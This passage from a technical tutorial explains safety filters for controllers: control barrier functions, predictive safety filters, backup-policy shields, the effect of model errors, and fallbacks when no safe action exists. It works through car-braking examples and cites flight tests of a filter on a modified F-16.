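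(20 − u)² ≤ 10(25 + u/2).

This holds for u between about 3.63 and the maximum of 5. If the controller proposes to coast, projection returns 3.63. But that action uses up all the spare distance, so from the next second on the car can avoid the wall only by braking fully. At 40 metres, full braking would be the only safe action, and at 30 metres no action would be safe.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and applies it to conversation too. In its hypothetical example, an AI system helping someone heat food should specify a microwave-safe bowl in advance. A sentence that leaves this out is harmless in itself but can lead to an accident. The set of safe actions is much harder to calculate for conversation than for a car, because it depends on what a person will do next.

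### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, which Min and Azizan used for their unicycle, turns safety over time into a constraint on the current action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The safe states are those where a function h(x) is zero or positive. The condition on the action is

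∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the unicycle's condition was the special case in which α(h) is a constant times h. At the boundary h can't fall, so the system can't cross. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state has an available action that meets the condition.

The condition is linear in u, so the half-space formula gives the nearest safe action if there are no other limits on u. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set, assuming that h is smooth, its slope is not zero on the boundary, and the controller's actions vary smoothly enough with the state.

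For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − h/v).

At 20 m/s, it requires the following braking:

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | None |
| 45 m | 5 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 | 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

The simpler choice h = d doesn't work. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on the brakes at that moment. A common remedy is to use the second derivative as well, for instance by requiring

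d²h/dt² + 2 dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

For the car, this gives u ≥ 2v − d. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, it requires no braking, even though only full braking would prevent a crash. The rule would be safe for a car with unlimited braking power, which could compensate by braking harder later.

When the controls have limits, Ames and colleagues suggest building h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving. The value of h in a state is the smallest safety margin that the manoeuvre would leave if it began there. For full braking towards a wall, this is d − v²/(2b). The resulting set is safe but can be too small. A set built from braking excludes a state 30 metres from the wall even if the car could easily steer around the wall.

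Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this idea on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The program simulates the turn from the current state and takes the smallest margin along it as h. Instead of projecting the pilot's command, it mixes the command with the turn, giving the turn a weight of

λ = exp(−β max(0, h)),

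where β is a positive setting. At the boundary λ is 1, so the aircraft follows the turn, which is known to be safe there. Well inside the safe set, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. Like an anchor method, this moves the command along a line towards a safe one, and it avoids calculating the slope of h, which is slow for a model as large as an aircraft's.

The filter passed all 14 test points during flights in September 2024, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they don't show how it would work with a learned controller that exploited the filter's weaknesses.

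### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter looks for a complete safe plan instead of using a formula for the safe set. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, the filter receives a proposed action p and finds a sequence of N actions that minimises

‖p − u₀‖

subject to

- x₀ = the current state;
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step, where f now predicts the next state;
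- every uᵢ is within the limits of the controls;
- every xᵢ satisfies the safety constraints;
- x_N is in a terminal safe set.

The controller applies only the first action, u₀, and solves the problem again at the next step. In effect, the filter projects p onto the set of actions that can begin a safe plan.

To keep the system safe after the plan ends, a known backup controller must be able to hold it in the terminal set forever. For the car, this set could be all states in which the car is stationary and has not hit the wall. One safe plan then guarantees another at the next step, because the controller can drop the action it just took and add one backup action at the end. By induction, a safe plan exists at every step if the first one exists and the model is exact.

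The length of the plan determines how cautious the filter is. At 20 m/s, the car takes at least four seconds to stop. If plans last four seconds and must end with the car stationary, the only possible plan is to brake fully from the start, even a kilometre from the wall. Ten-second plans would let the car keep going, but they require more computation at every step.

Some filters use a fixed backup policy in place of a full optimisation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The first builds a barrier function from the backup policy and projects each action. The second, Model Predictive Shielding, simulates one step of the controller's own policy followed by the backup policy. It allows the proposed action if the simulated trajectory is safe, and otherwise switches to the backup. The third, gatekeeper, simulates the controller for longer and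 looks for the latest safe time to switch.

Switching later can avoid unnecessary interventions. Suppose a car is about to steer around a wall 30 metres ahead, and its backup is to brake in a straight line. Switching to the backup after one step would end in a crash, so Model Predictive Shielding rejects the action. Gatekeeper can find that braking will be safe once the car has steered past the wall, so it allows the action. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the controller's action unchanged in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does. However, gatekeeper has to predict the controller's behaviour for longer, and it can find only switching times within its chosen horizon.

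### When the model is wrong

Barrier functions and predictive filters both depend on a model of how actions change the state. If the model overestimates the car's brakes, they treat some states as safe even though a crash is already unavoidable. A filter that assumes braking of 5 m/s² accepts a speed of 20 m/s at 40 metres from the wall. On a wet road, where the brakes might provide only 4 m/s², the car would need 50 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at 8.9 m/s.

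Krasowski and colleagues say that a hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system could do that affects safety. The model can be simpler than the system, as long as its errors are on the cautious side. For the car, it could use the weakest braking expected on any road. Other road users are harder to cover, since almost any driver could cause a collision on purpose. Engineers often settle for a weaker requirement that doesn't count a collision as the controller's failure if others made it inevitable.

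The F-16 tests included a small failure of this kind. Singletary and colleagues limited the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g. In their model, the aircraft approaches the commanded load gradually and never overshoots it, so limiting the command also limits the load. In flight, delays in the aircraft's control system caused the measured load to exceed the limits by fractions of a g, which the proof had ruled out. The overshoot was harmless in these tests.

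A barrier function can return a system to the safe set after a disturbance makes h negative, because the condition requires h to rise again. Ames and colleagues present this as a practical advantage. The system can recover only if its controls are strong enough. The car at 30 metres, for example, would need brakes 50% stronger than it has.

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how much error a learned filter can tolerate. A network predicts how dangerous different settings of the barrier condition would be, and the controller chooses its settings from these predictions. Suppose perfect predictions would satisfy the barrier condition by at least δ, and a prediction error of ε can reduce this by at most Lε. The condition then still holds if Lε ≤ δ. If the value of the condition changes at a rate of at most V, the time between actions must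 also satisfy

Δt ≤ (δ − Lε)/V.

With δ = 1, L = 10 and V = 5, perfect predictions allow 0.2 seconds between actions. A prediction error of 0.05 cuts this to 0.1 seconds, and an error of 0.1 leaves no time. The theorem covers errors in the predicted danger but assumes the equations of motion are right.

Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of training examples that most worsened predictions in dangerous situations. This reduced the prediction error by 35.6%. In a simulated course with 16 obstacles, the original controller had three collisions and the retrained one had none. A single course is weak evidence of how much the cleaner data would help elsewhere.

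An earlier filter, presented in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), uses a model learned from data and accounts for the model's uncertainty. With a chosen probability, the true state stays within a certain distance of the planned one, and this distance grows along the plan. The filter therefore tightens the constraints more at later steps. This gives safety at a stated probability, provided the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

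### When no safe output exists

Projection has no solution if the safe region is empty. This can happen because the rules conflict, a margin is too large, or a disturbance has pushed the system into a state from which no safe trajectory exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that even small model errors can leave a predictive filter without a solution.

One response is to prepare a fallback. The 2018 filter keeps its last safe plan. If it can't find a new one, it follows the old plan and then switches to the backup controller for the terminal set. This works if the old plan is still safe, but there is no guarantee if a disturbance has already made it unsafe. The fallback must also suit the system. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, so the F-16's fallback was a turn.

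*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also switches to a fixed policy when its projection has no solution. It then mixes the result with a safe policy, one whose costs are known to be low. If an untested policy could cost up to 10, the safe policy costs 1 and the limit is 4, then giving the safe policy a weight of 2/3 keeps the cost within the limit, since 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. The method's "zero constraint violation" refers to expected costs, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. This guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the method estimates the costs and the system's behaviour from data.

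If there is no safe fallback, the controller can choose the action that violates the safety constraints least. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 method adds a slack to each safety constraint, which is the amount by which the plan may break it. The limits on the controls, such as maximum braking force, stay fixed because they are physical. The method first finds the plan with the smallest total slack. Among the actions that need no more slack than this, it then picks the one closest to the proposed action. When a safe plan exists, all the slacks are zero and the method works like an ordinary filter.

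Minimising the slack at each step doesn't ensure that the system ever becomes safe again, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints a little more at each later step of the plan and use a barrier function for the final state. They prove that, if there are no further disturbances, the total slack then falls from one step to the next, which brings the system back towards the states where a safe plan exists. This recovery is useful when a temporary violation does little harm, as when a room becomes slightly too warm, but not when the violation causes lasting damage, as in a car crash.

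Which output violates the constraints least also depends on how the designer measures violations. Suppose a road has a minimum speed of 2, but a pedestrian nearby makes any speed above 1 unsafe. Minimising the sum of the squared violations gives a speed of 1.5, which breaks each limit by 0.5. The right speed is 1 or less, because driving too slowly is much less dangerous than hitting someone. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which constraints the controller should break first.
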